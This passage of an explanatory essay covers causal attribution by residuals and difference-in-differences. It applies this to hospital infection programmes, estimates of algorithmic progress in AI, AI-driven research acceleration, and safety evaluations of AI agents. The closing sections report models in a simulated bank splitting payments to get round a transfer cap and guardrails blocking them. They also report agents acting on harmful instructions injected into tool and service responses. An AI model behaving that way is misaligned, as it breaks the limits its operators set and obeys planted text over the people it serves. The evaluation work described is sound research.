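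Whether trends are parallel also depends on the scale. Suppose infections fall from 8 to 4 per 1,000 catheter-days in treated hospitals and from 4 to 2 in control hospitals. The treated hospitals' rate fell by 2 more infections per 1,000 catheter-days, but both groups' rates halved, so in percentage terms the programme added nothing. The evaluator has to decide which scale makes sense before looking at the result. The choice hardly matters for the HIV clinics, because the two groups started only 3 points apart.

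Missing data are a bigger problem for the HIV study. Only 25 of the 40 selected control clinics supplied enough data to be included. If the missing 15 were improving more slowly than the others, the control group's gain of 6 points is too high, which makes the estimated effect of 5 points too low.

### Controls that improved as much or more

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in larger hospital programmes. The second phase of the Safer Patients Initiative, a broad British hospital safety programme, ran from 2007 to 2009 and aimed, among other things, to help ward staff notice when a patient was deteriorating. Reviewers who read the case notes without knowing which group a hospital belonged to found that nurses' monitoring of patients had improved markedly, but at the same rate in the control hospitals. Use of hand-washing materials also rose at a similar pace in both groups.

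Clay-Williams, Nosrati and colleagues (2014), in *Do large-scale hospital- and system-wide interventions improve patient outcomes*, note that the organisers chose hospitals they expected to succeed. This would normally make a programme look better than it is, so the lack of any advantage over the controls is more striking.

The MERIT trial had a stronger design because it assigned hospitals at random. It tested medical emergency teams, which ward staff can call when a patient suddenly gets worse. The researchers counted unexpected deaths, unplanned admissions to intensive care, and cardiac arrests in patients without a do-not-resuscitate order. These events fell by 0.39 per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with teams and by 1.41 in the control hospitals.

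A before-and-after study of the first group would have reported a modest success. Difference-in-differences instead gives about one more event per 1,000 admissions than expected without the teams. With a p-value of 0.30, this is weak evidence that the teams did harm, but it is no evidence that they helped.

### How a general improvement can hide a real effect

Chen and colleagues warn against concluding from such results that the programmes do not work. Health systems tend to evaluate a programme when concern about a problem is already high, and the same concern leads hospitals outside the programme to act on it. This "rising tide", as they call it, also improves the hospitals in the programme, which may leave the programme less to achieve.

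Suppose staff follow the recommended practice for 50% of catheters, and the highest achievable rate is 90%. A programme alone would raise the rate to 80%, and so would national publicity alone. If all hospitals get the publicity but only treated hospitals get the programme, treated hospitals reach 90% and control hospitals reach 80%. Difference-in-differences would estimate the programme's effect at 10 points, though the programme would have added 30 without the publicity. The interaction is negative because the two together add less than the sum of their separate effects.

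The 10 points are still a correct estimate of what the programme added in that country in those years, but they would mislead a health ministry considering the programme in a country without a similar campaign. Chen and colleagues' argument therefore limits how far one can generalise from a null result, but it does not turn the result into evidence of benefit. To find out whether the programme would achieve more where care is not already improving, someone has to test it there.

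Chen and colleagues name Matching Michigan as a likely example. Chopra and Shojania observe that English units still had room to improve, since their infections went on to fall by about 60%. That rules out the simplest version of the argument, in which units were already close to the limit when the programme began, but other changes could still have brought them there while it was running, as in the example above.

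A similar improvement in both groups can also come from contamination, in which control sites learn about the intervention from treated sites and copy it. In that case, the programme caused some of the controls' improvement, and difference-in-differences understates its effect. If the controls were instead responding to national pressure, they would have improved without the programme.

Chen and colleagues rank the kinds of evidence for a rising tide. The strongest is data showing a similar improvement across the whole health system, including places outside the study. The next strongest is evidence that both groups had started to improve before the intervention began, because the controls could not yet have copied it. Interviews showing strong motivation in both groups are weaker, and press articles or government reports showing widespread concern are the weakest. To establish contamination,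 an evaluator has to show that parts of the intervention spread from the study's treated sites to its controls.

The case for a rising tide is strong for the Safer Patients Initiative. National data showed more hand-washing and fewer infections throughout England, and monitoring had begun to improve before the programme. The researchers recruited the control hospitals afterwards and took their data from existing records, so staff there did not know at the time that they were controls. Clay-Williams and colleagues rated the risk of contamination as high, but they meant similar safety programmes running at the same time, which Chen and colleagues would count as part of the rising tide.

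In MERIT, the control hospitals agreed not to publicise the emergency teams internally or change how their cardiac arrest teams worked. An earlier study had estimated 26 events per 1,000 admissions, but both groups had about 7 when the trial began. Different hospitals or counting methods may explain some of the difference, but the difference suggests that much of the possible improvement had happened before the trial.

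The evidence is more mixed for Matching Michigan. MRSA infections were falling nationally and the government had for years been pressing hospitals to act, but England had no national record of catheter infections before 2009 that could show when they began to decline. The public website also makes it hard to rule out that the programme influenced units still waiting to join.

An intervention's effect can sometimes be detected even when outcomes are already improving. Chen and colleagues cite a training programme for operating theatre teams that significantly reduced deaths after surgery, even though the annual death rate in the control group also fell, by 7%. Dixon-Woods and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned hospitals in a new setting to Keystone's programme, in which infections fell faster than the existing downward trend. They also cite a comparison of 95 Keystone hospitals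 with 364 others nearby. Deaths in hospital fell more in the Keystone group, but the fall in deaths within 30 days was not significantly different.

The randomised trial is the best evidence that the programme itself prevents infections. It does not confirm Keystone's 66% reduction, because the trial's controls were improving too, and Michigan's hospitals may have been on a similar trend before the project began. The English result doesn't contradict the trial. Michigan's units had frequent conference calls and residential workshops, whereas English units had two training days and little contact afterwards. The English units were also already familiar with most of the practices.

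### Infection rates in England since the programme

England set up a national surveillance system for these infections in 2016. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* (Conroy, Mazzella and colleagues, 2025) reports between 1.7 and 2.0 catheter infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the three years before the pandemic. The rate rose to 3.3 in 2020/21 and had fallen to 2.2 by 2022/23.

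All of these rates are higher than the 1.48 at the end of Matching Michigan, but they don't show that the earlier gains were lost. In Matching Michigan, staff judged whether a catheter had caused an infection. The newer system collects test results and then applies fixed rules to them. For bacteria that normally live on the skin, it requires a second positive sample within 48 hours, and units reported one in only about 5% of cases. That rule probably misses some real infections, while other rules may count cases that a doctor would have attributed to another source. The mix of hospitals also differs, because only 30% to 38% of adult units took part each year.

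Measurement may also explain part of the pandemic increase. The rate of all bloodstream infections acquired in the units rose by 75% in 2020/21. Recorded infections rose by 62%, but recorded bed-days fell by 7%, even though hospitals were opening extra intensive care beds. Among units that reported every year, bed-days rose and the infection rate still increased by 58%.

Catheter infections fell by a third between 2020/21 and 2022/23. A hospital that launched a prevention programme in spring 2021 could have reported a fall of that size even if the programme had had no effect.

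## Algorithmic progress in AI, measured as what computing power does not explain

In 1957 the economist Robert Solow subtracted the contributions of more capital and more labour from the growth of the American economy and found that much of the growth remained. Economists call this remainder the Solow residual and often label it technology. Moses Abramovitz, who had found a similar remainder a year earlier, called it a measure of our ignorance. The residual became smaller when later economists counted workers' education as a separate input.

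Researchers often estimate progress in AI algorithms in the same way. They take the improvement in AI models, subtract the part that comes from using more computing power in training (called compute), and credit the rest to better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives the usual model as

C = A × T

where C is an index of capability, T is training compute, and A, the supposed quality of the algorithms, is whatever C/T turns out to be. There is no concurrent control, because no group of laboratories kept to the methods of 2012 while their computing power grew. But researchers can rebuild a design from 2012 and train it today, which gives them a check that hospital evaluators never had.

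### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analysed about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text, and its loss measures how bad its predictions are. The researchers started from a scaling law, a formula that relates the loss to the size of the model and the amount of training data:

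loss = E + a / N^α + b / D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the amount of training text, and E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. The exponents α and β determine how quickly the loss falls as N and D grow. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D.

To allow for better algorithms, Ho and colleagues assumed that parameters and data both become more effective by a fixed percentage each year. The data term then becomes

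(b / D^β) × e^(−g × years)

Here g is the rate at which this part of the loss falls over time for a fixed amount of data. Dividing g by β gives the growth rate of "effective data", the amount of data that would have produced the same fall under the old methods. The researchers did the same for parameters and added the two growth rates.

This model's only measure of algorithmic quality is the publication date, so its estimate of algorithmic progress includes anything that improved over the period apart from the size of AI models and datasets.

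The researchers found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. They extrapolated that better algorithms improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have. Compute itself grew about a million-fold. Differences in the halving time compound over nine years, so 14.3 months implies a gain of about 190-fold and 4.5 months implies about 17 million-fold.

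Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive and noted that they had not observed even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. They could not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better data. They also thought researchers might have adopted more favourable ways of testing models over the years, though the effect was probably too small to explain the result.

### Rebuilding the old designs

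In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They used ablation, removing one component and keeping the rest to see what that component contributes. They replaced modern components of a small language model with older ones and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

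Most individual changes less than doubled training efficiency. All the changes together, including the switch from the LSTM, the standard design before 2017, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the gains from the separate experiments would have given 21.7 times. The improvements overlap, perhaps because several of them solve the same problem. An evaluator who multiplied the separate gains would credit the known changes with nearly three times their joint effect and leave too small a residual for everything else.

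Gundlach and colleagues then added published estimates for changes they had not tested: about 2-fold for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, 3-fold for better data, and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into units. This brought the total to about 76-fold, 290 times smaller than 22,000-fold.

The researchers looked for the missing gain in the effect of scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to the best loss that each design achieved with compute C:

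LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^−0.067

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × C^−0.093

The Transformer's loss falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows, so its advantage is larger in bigger training runs. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a loss 3.4 above the minimum of 1.9, and 29 times as much to reach a loss 2.5 above it. On the fitted curves, every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

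The other change that depends on scale is a rebalancing of model size and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to use most of any extra compute to train larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The choice between these approaches matters more in very large training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these effects to a typical large training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations:

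| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total gain (log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Rebalancing of model size and data | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Changes that help equally at every scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

If these figures are right, most of what Ho and colleagues measured was an interaction between algorithms and compute. The Transformer was published in 2017, but it kept producing apparent algorithmic progress because laboratories trained it with more compute each year. A model that measures algorithms by publication date cannot distinguish these gains from a steady supply of new ideas.

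*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates the problem with an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

In this model, better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to use them. Once algorithm quality (A) exceeds compute (T), capability (C) is T × T, so an analyst who divides C by T gets T. The analyst would then record every increase in compute as algorithmic progress, and this apparent progress would end as soon as compute stopped growing.

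### How far the experiments can be trusted

Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolated total of 3,360 is 6.5 times smaller than Ho and colleagues' 22,000. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, other untested innovations or errors in their exponents could explain the gap. The totals also cover different periods, 2012 to 2023 for Gundlach and colleagues and 2014 to 2023 for Ho and colleagues. At one doubling every 8.4 months, the gain over eleven years would be about 54,000-fold, which would widen the gap to 16-fold. But Ho and colleagues' confidence interval is so wide that it includes 3,360 over either period.

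A more serious weakness is how far the results are extrapolated. The largest models in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters. Anson Ho, a lead author of the 22,000-fold estimate, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ operations, about five orders of magnitude short of the runs to which their results are extrapolated. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller, the total would fall from 3,360 to 485, and if it were 25% larger, the total would rise to 35,860, even if the curves still matched the results at 10¹⁶ operations.

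The fits are tight, so the main risk is that the LSTMs were poorly tuned. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the difference between the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues mention a precedent. SGD, an older training method, long seemed much worse than its successor for Transformers, until other researchers found settings that removed most of the gap.

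The total has already changed once, falling by about half. A forum comment, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data*, quotes what appears to be the paper's first version, which gave a total of 6,930 and a gap of only 3.18-fold. The commenter thought such close agreement was too good and should be treated with caution.

The conclusion about where the gain came from is more robust than the estimate of its size, because the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain across the whole range from 485 to 35,860. But that conclusion assumes the LSTM would have continued along the same curve at scales where nobody has trained one for this purpose. The estimate for rebalancing also assumes that developers followed the 2020 advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the evidence against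 the usual model conclusive, which seems too strong.

### Why the rate depends on the reference model

Suppose a laboratory trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer every year, using the same design but more compute each time. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the models' efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage increases with scale. The models are always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so their growth rate by that comparison is zero.

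Both figures are correct, but the laboratory has not invented anything in the meantime. A forecaster who saw only the 63% figure might expect the same growth to continue if compute stopped increasing, but that growth would stop too. The comparison with an ordinary Transformer is therefore more useful for judging whether new ideas are still making current models more efficient.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the performance level chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 7.7 months at 60% accuracy, but every 0.67 months at 88%, which was close to the accuracy of the best models of the time.

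### Laboratories choose how much compute to use

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, found another problem in Ho and colleagues' method. They assume that all laboratories have equally good algorithms in any given year, but some have better ones and can see this in small experiments before deciding how much data and compute to use. Algorithm quality is then a confounder, because it affects both the size of the training run and the loss.

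The bias could go either way. A laboratory with better algorithms may need less data to beat its competitors. Models trained on little data would then perform surprisingly well, so the fit would underestimate the effect of data and attribute too much of the improvement to publication date. But if the laboratories with the best algorithms also collect the most data, the fit would overestimate the effect of data and underestimate algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year was estimated at 93% when algorithm quality and data had a correlation of −0.5, and at 16.5% when the correlation was +0.5.

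The published estimate may be too high. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed put the exponent β at about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gives about 0.04. They divide by β to get the rate of progress, so a value nine times too small makes the rate nine times too high. Ho calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper, although the paper had attributed the low exponent to the scale of the models in its dataset.

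Whitfill offers the factor of nine only as a first estimate, and it is probably too large. The factor divides an exponential growth rate, so if the same correction held for parameters as well as data, the 22,000-fold gain would shrink to about 3-fold. Gundlach and colleagues measured a 7.9-fold gain in small models alone. Their experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because they chose the algorithms and the amount of compute themselves.

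### Better data as the main cause

A language model can also improve because its developers trained it on better text. Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that "algorithmic progress" is therefore a misleading name for "the remainder after compute". Ho now agrees that the term is probably a misnomer. He points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, have fairly similar designs. He thinks efficiency may have grown tenfold a year, which would be about a million-fold increase between the two models, and he doubts that the changes in design could explain a gain that large.

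Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested the claim on pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They trained small models using different combinations of model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy tasks, mostly multiple-choice questions. Replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one made training 12.0 times as efficient, while the equivalent change in model design made it 3.7 times as efficient.

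Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because the sum of a design effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But effects that add in test scores do not necessarily multiply as savings in compute. Multiplying the two gains, 12.0 and 3.7, gives about 44, whereas their joint estimate of 1.57-fold a year comes to about 15-fold over six years. As in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations, the combined gain was about a third of the product.

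The result conflicts less with Gundlach and colleagues' findings than it seems to. Patel and Han's oldest design, GPT-2, is already a Transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to the Transformer, the largest source of progress in Gundlach and colleagues' account. The two studies also measured different outcomes. Gundlach and colleagues measured loss on a fixed dataset and ran no experiments on data, so they could not detect whether a model had learned more useful things from better text.

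Patel and Han also doubt that their ratio would hold for the largest models. A small model has little capacity and benefits a lot from carefully selected text, but a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Much work on model design has also gone into preventing very large training runs from failing, which doesn't show up as an efficiency gain in a small run. The results also depend on the choice of test. A 2020 dataset rich in scientific papers, code and legal opinions did worse than its predecessor, perhaps because such text helps little with questions in everyday English.

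Some of the apparent gain from data comes from uncounted compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Ho cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute that went into the larger model. In the general bias formula, this means the evaluator has subtracted too little for compute and credited the difference to algorithms.

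Millidge saw signs in 2025 that algorithms were beginning to contribute more than in the previous few years. He cited new architectures, a new optimiser and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. He added that the gains from reinforcement learning also owed a lot to data.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

| Source | Basis | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
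|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Published models, pretraining | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1-fold | 1.8 to 2.6 |
| Patel and Han | Small experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49 to 1.65 |
| Epoch AI | Ho's personal judgement, all stages of training | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

The ranges are not comparable. The first is a 95% confidence interval, which Epoch AI recalculated with newer data. Gundlach and colleagues' range accounts only for a 25% error in the exponent gap, and Patel and Han's leaves out most of the uncertainty about tuning. Ho's is an 80% interval that he says might change from day to day.

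Ho's figure is the highest partly because it includes post-training, the later stages that teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. He also gives weight to other estimates based on published models, whose central values run from 3-fold to 20-fold a year. These estimates are fragile. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Extrapolated to a year, that comparison implies a 5¹²-fold gain, or about 240 million-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports very wide ranges from direct comparisons between models, and too little data to test whether the gains depend on scale.

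Different methods all suggest a gain of several-fold a year, and Ho doubts that this is a coincidence. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three published rates, equivalent to the required compute halving every 8, 6 and 7½ months. But two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

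The evidence supports rapid progress in what developers can get from a given amount of compute, but not a precise rate or the claim that algorithms caused all of that progress. The experiments are better evidence about causes than the fits to published models, though the experiments cover small models and, so far, little post-training.

### Acceleration attributable to AI

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a safety threshold that depends on how much AI speeds up AI research. Deciding whether a model has crossed such a threshold requires estimating how fast research would have gone without AI help, and the residual cannot provide that estimate.

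Suppose a capability index used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30, and that faster growth in compute accounts for 7 of the extra points and newly purchased data for 3. Without AI assistance, the index would have risen by 25 points, so AI assistance raised the rate of progress by a fifth. Crediting AI assistance with the whole increase would wrongly imply that it doubled the rate.

The opposite error, missing a real acceleration, is more dangerous. If a chip shortage alone would have cut progress to 8 points but AI assistance raised it to 16, the index would show almost no acceleration, even though AI had doubled the rate. A steady trend is therefore weak evidence that no such threshold has been crossed.

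Subtracting all improvements in data would also be a mistake if AI systems had made some of them. Better data would then be a mediator, a factor through which the intervention affects the outcome. Improvements made by AI may become common. Patel and Han cite the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in datasets look like work that automated researchers could do by trial and error.

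The estimated size of an acceleration can depend on where an analyst thinks the trend changed. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that growth in a capability index rises 4.28-fold, from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, if the change is placed at Claude Opus 4.6. Reading the graph by eye, the post also estimates that the index rose about 8 points in the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. That gain would previously have taken about six months, which implies a threefold acceleration. Neither figure measures how much of the acceleration came from AI assistance.

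In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model did not cross the company's threshold for "dramatic AI-attributable acceleration". Anthropic said the model's research abilities were comparable to Claude Mythos 5's and that the model was not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. This is relevant evidence, but a model that cannot replace researchers might still make them much faster.

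Outsiders can only partly check such a judgement. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The review drew on public test results, but some of the evidence about acceleration came from internal monitoring that Anthropic shared with METR and did not publish. A company could measure the effect more directly by randomly assigning research tasks to staff with and without AI assistance, although faster work on individual tasks would not show how much the whole research programme had sped up.

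## Unsafe results from AI agents, counted against the model or its scaffold

An AI agent combines a language model with a scaffold, the software that splits up tasks, calls tools and returns the results to the model. Developers often test a model's safety by asking it questions directly, without a scaffold. If the same model scores worse inside a scaffold, some of the difference may come from changes in how the questions reach the model or how the evaluator reads its answers, so the lower score alone doesn't show that the scaffold made the model less safe.

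*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) gave six models the same 2,617 questions and compared each model's direct answers with its answers in three scaffolds. The models were DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6. In the ReAct scaffold, the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools such as a calculator. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviews the first copy's answer, which the first copy may then revise. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model breaks the question into parts, answers each part separately and combines the results.

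The questions came from four tests. BBQ checks whether a model relies on stereotypes about social groups, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. The sycophancy test checks whether the model agrees with an opinion the user has just expressed. Gringras combined XSTest and OR-Bench into the fourth test, which checks whether the model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones that look similar. A "safe" answer therefore means something different in each test, and in TruthfulQA it means a correct one.

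| Test | Safe when answering directly | Change with ReAct | Change with critic | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 90.8% | −0.2 | −7.6 | −8.3 |
| TruthfulQA | 83.5% | +0.6 | +4.1 | −19.3 |
| Sycophancy | 33.8% | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.2 |
| XSTest and OR-Bench | 74.5% | −5.2 | −0.5 | +6.7 |
| All answers | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

The changes are in percentage points. Overall, map-reduce produced one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The other two scaffolds changed the total by less than 2 points, which Gringras had set in advance as the smallest difference likely to matter. But these small totals include larger effects that partly cancel out, such as the critic's loss on BBQ and its gain on TruthfulQA. The effects also varied widely between models. On the sycophancy test, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8.

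The comparison removes background trends and differences between models, but each scaffold had its own prompts, and Gringras could not separate their effect from that of the scaffold's structure. The critic had instructions to look for bias, among other faults. On BBQ questions where the passage states the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9% with the critic. In a follow-up experiment with the same number of steps, stronger instructions to look for bias made models answer "unknown" to such questions much more often. BBQ's scoring counts these overcautious answers as unsafe.

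Gringras also built the test software largely with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Excluding Opus from the results changes the map-reduce effect from −7.3 points to −5.6.

### How much of the loss came from the answer format

The tests on which map-reduce worsened results, BBQ and TruthfulQA, are both multiple-choice. When a model split a question into parts, it usually left out the answer options. Gringras traced 150 runs, half of which started from a question with options, and found signs of the options in only 8 of the 423 inputs to the separate parts. The final step received the whole question again, but it had to choose an option using notes written without them.

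To test whether this mattered, Gringras restored the options to every part, with an instruction to consider them. Five models each answered 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under ordinary map-reduce and 186 with the options restored, so it recovered 91% of its loss. DeepSeek recovered 66%, Mistral 63%, GPT-5.2 40% and Llama none. Together, the models lost 173 safe answers to map-reduce and regained 103, or about 60%.

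The first version of the paper, from March 2026, credited the part of the loss that the options did not restore to "genuine alignment effects". This was residual attribution, because some of that loss could also have come from errors in combining the partial answers or from background information that the parts still lacked. The revised version drops the claim and says that the experiment cannot divide the loss between format and reasoning. Even the 60% is the joint effect of the options and the added instruction.

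A separate experiment compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended versions of them. When the models had to write their own answers, safe answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy, from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ and from 79.3% to 85.0% on TruthfulQA. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, correct answers fell from 85.4% to 76.2%. These gaps are larger than the overall effects of ReAct and the critic, but they also include any effect of changing the scorer from a program for the multiple-choice answers to another language model for the open-ended ones.

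The March version used this experiment to explain the map-reduce loss as a conversion from one format to the other. The direction of the gap does not fit that explanation, because open-ended questions raised scores on BBQ and TruthfulQA, whereas map-reduce lowered them. The experiment that restored the options is much better evidence, because it changed the scaffold that had caused the loss.

### Unreadable answers scored as unsafe

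On the multiple-choice tests, a program looks for the letter of the model's final answer. If it cannot find one, Gringras's main analysis counts the answer as unsafe. The recorded score is therefore

recorded safe rate = readable share × safe share of readable answers

A scaffold can lower this score by making answers harder to read, even if it makes the readable ones safer. This happened with Gemini on BBQ and TruthfulQA. The program could not read 1.0% of its direct answers and 3.4% of its ReAct answers. In rounded figures per 1,000 answers:

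| Gemini 3 Pro | Safe | Unsafe | Unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 935 | 55 | 10 |
| ReAct | 918 | 48 | 34 |

If unreadable answers count as unsafe, ReAct lowers Gemini's score from 93.5% to 91.8% (a drop of 1.6 points before rounding). If they are left out, ReAct raises the score from 94.4% to 95.0%. Gemini gave slightly fewer readable unsafe answers with ReAct than without it, so the whole apparent loss came from the extra unreadable answers.

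Some of those failures came from a mistake in the set-up. Gringras meant to let models write up to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text) inside scaffolds, but a configuration error limited them to 1,024. Gemini's answers were unreadable 3.0% of the time when requests went through OpenRouter, a service that forwards them to model providers, and 0.6% of the time through either of Google's own services. ReAct answers to BBQ questions sent through OpenRouter were the most likely to end close to the limit. Under the counting rule, failures that a higher limit might have prevented counted against the scaffold.

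Leaving out the unreadable answers doesn't solve the problem, because it assumes that they would have been as safe as the readable ones. Long answers are more likely to reach the limit, and models may write longer answers to harder questions. ReAct's remaining answers would then come from an easier set of questions than the direct answers. Readability is a mediator between the scaffold and the score, and selecting answers by a mediator can make two groups differ even if they started with the same questions.

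The figures in the table limit how wrong either estimate can be. ReAct would be 1.7 points better if all the unreadable ReAct answers would have been safe and all the unreadable direct answers unsafe, and 2.7 points worse in the opposite case. If the same share of unreadable answers would have been safe in both conditions, ReAct would be better only if that share were above about 70%. Rerunning the unreadable items with a higher limit could narrow this range.

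The right rule depends on the question. A company deploying the agent needs usable answers, so it has good reason to count an unreadable one as a failure. Someone studying whether ReAct makes Gemini more biased or less truthful has no such reason. Reporting both figures, as Gringras does, at least shows when the conclusion depends on the rule.

Counting unreadable answers as unsafe mostly doesn't explain the safety loss under the map-reduce scaffold. Opus lost 14.7 points on the multiple-choice tests when unreadable answers counted as unsafe and 10.7 when they were excluded. DeepSeek lost slightly less when they counted as unsafe, 23.1 points rather than 25.0, because more of its direct answers than its map-reduce answers were unreadable. Map-reduce reduced overall safety in all 18 combinations of models, tests and counting rules that Gringras tried in his main check.

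A scoring program can also misread an answer. In a smaller comparison of commercial agent frameworks, a scorer mistook the word "I" at the start of a sentence for answer option I. One framework wrote long sentences and another wrote single letters, so the error contributed to a 48-point gap between their scores. Correcting it reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the error by reading the answers, after the statistical checks had failed to detect it.

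### Attempts that a guardrail blocks

Counting only the harm that occurs can produce the opposite error and make a model look safer than it is. Agents often work behind a guardrail, a separate control that blocks forbidden actions. The amount of harm then depends on both:

effect rate = attempt rate × share of attempts that get through

Suppose one model attempts a forbidden action in 40% of runs and its guardrail stops 95% of the attempts, while another model attempts one in 4% of runs and its guardrail stops half. Both systems cause harm in 2% of runs, but if the guardrails failed, the first would cause harm in 40% of runs and the second in 4%. An evaluator who compared only the harm rates would credit the first model for a low rate that is mostly due to its guardrail.

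In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) measured attempts to break the rules separately from their effects. They put two older models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B, in charge of payments at a simulated bank. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and prohibited splitting larger payments to get round the cap. In one version the software blocked forbidden transfers, in another it recorded them but let them through, and in a third the models could only reply in text.

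In the text-only version, Llama never gave advice that broke the rules. With tools, its violation rate ranged from 12% to 85% depending on the kind of request. The researchers conclude that access to tools caused the change. Part of the difference arises because the two versions measured different things, since a model without tools cannot make a forbidden transfer. But the instructions were the same, so the result is still good evidence that a model's refusals in conversation do not predict what it will do with tools.

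When requests required some arithmetic first, Llama attempted violations in 82% of runs, while violations took effect in 41%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the guardrail, but their design does not support this. They counted attempts in the version where the guardrail blocked violations, and effects in the version where no guardrail was operating.

The gap may be an arithmetic error. The researchers ran 50 scenarios of each kind in each version, and 41% of 50 is not a whole number. They report a sample of 100, which matches the two versions with tools combined. If Llama broke the rules in 41 of 50 runs in each version, its violation rate was 82% in both, and of the 100 combined runs, 82 contained a violation and 41 contained one that took effect. This is an inference from the published percentages, and only the raw counts could confirm it.

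The study's broader point holds without the 41% figure. In the version with blocking, a score based on harm alone would have rated Llama perfectly safe, but only because the guardrail kept any violation from taking effect. An evaluator can avoid crediting the model for the guardrail's effect by counting both attempted violations and those that take effect in the same runs.

### Unsafe runs and the way tasks are built

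An evaluator can also misattribute unsafe behaviour by counting which features unsafe runs have in common. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, show this with ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs in which the agent was given some material containing harmful instructions. They asked whether agents were more likely to act on instructions in responses from online services than on those in local files and similar sources.

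Service responses were involved in 84.9% of the 9,199 unsafe runs because they were common among all runs. The benchmark's designers had used them in 225 of the 266 pairs of tasks that the researchers could classify, or 84.6%. The 84.9% figure is therefore not evidence of a serious weakness in how agents handle these responses.

After adjusting for the type of behaviour and the method of attack, the odds of an unsafe result were 1.15 times as high with service responses. The interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data are compatible with a considerable effect in either direction. The researchers could also identify when the agent first encountered the instruction in 97% of the service cases but only 69% of the others, just below their 70% minimum. They concluded that the data could not show whether the route mattered.

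### Replaying a run with one element changed

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that the usual way of explaining an agent's failure has the same weakness. A person or a language model reads the record of a finished run and names the step that went wrong. That step may have caused the failure or merely come before it. To tell which, an evaluator needs to know the counterfactual, or how the run would have continued without that step.

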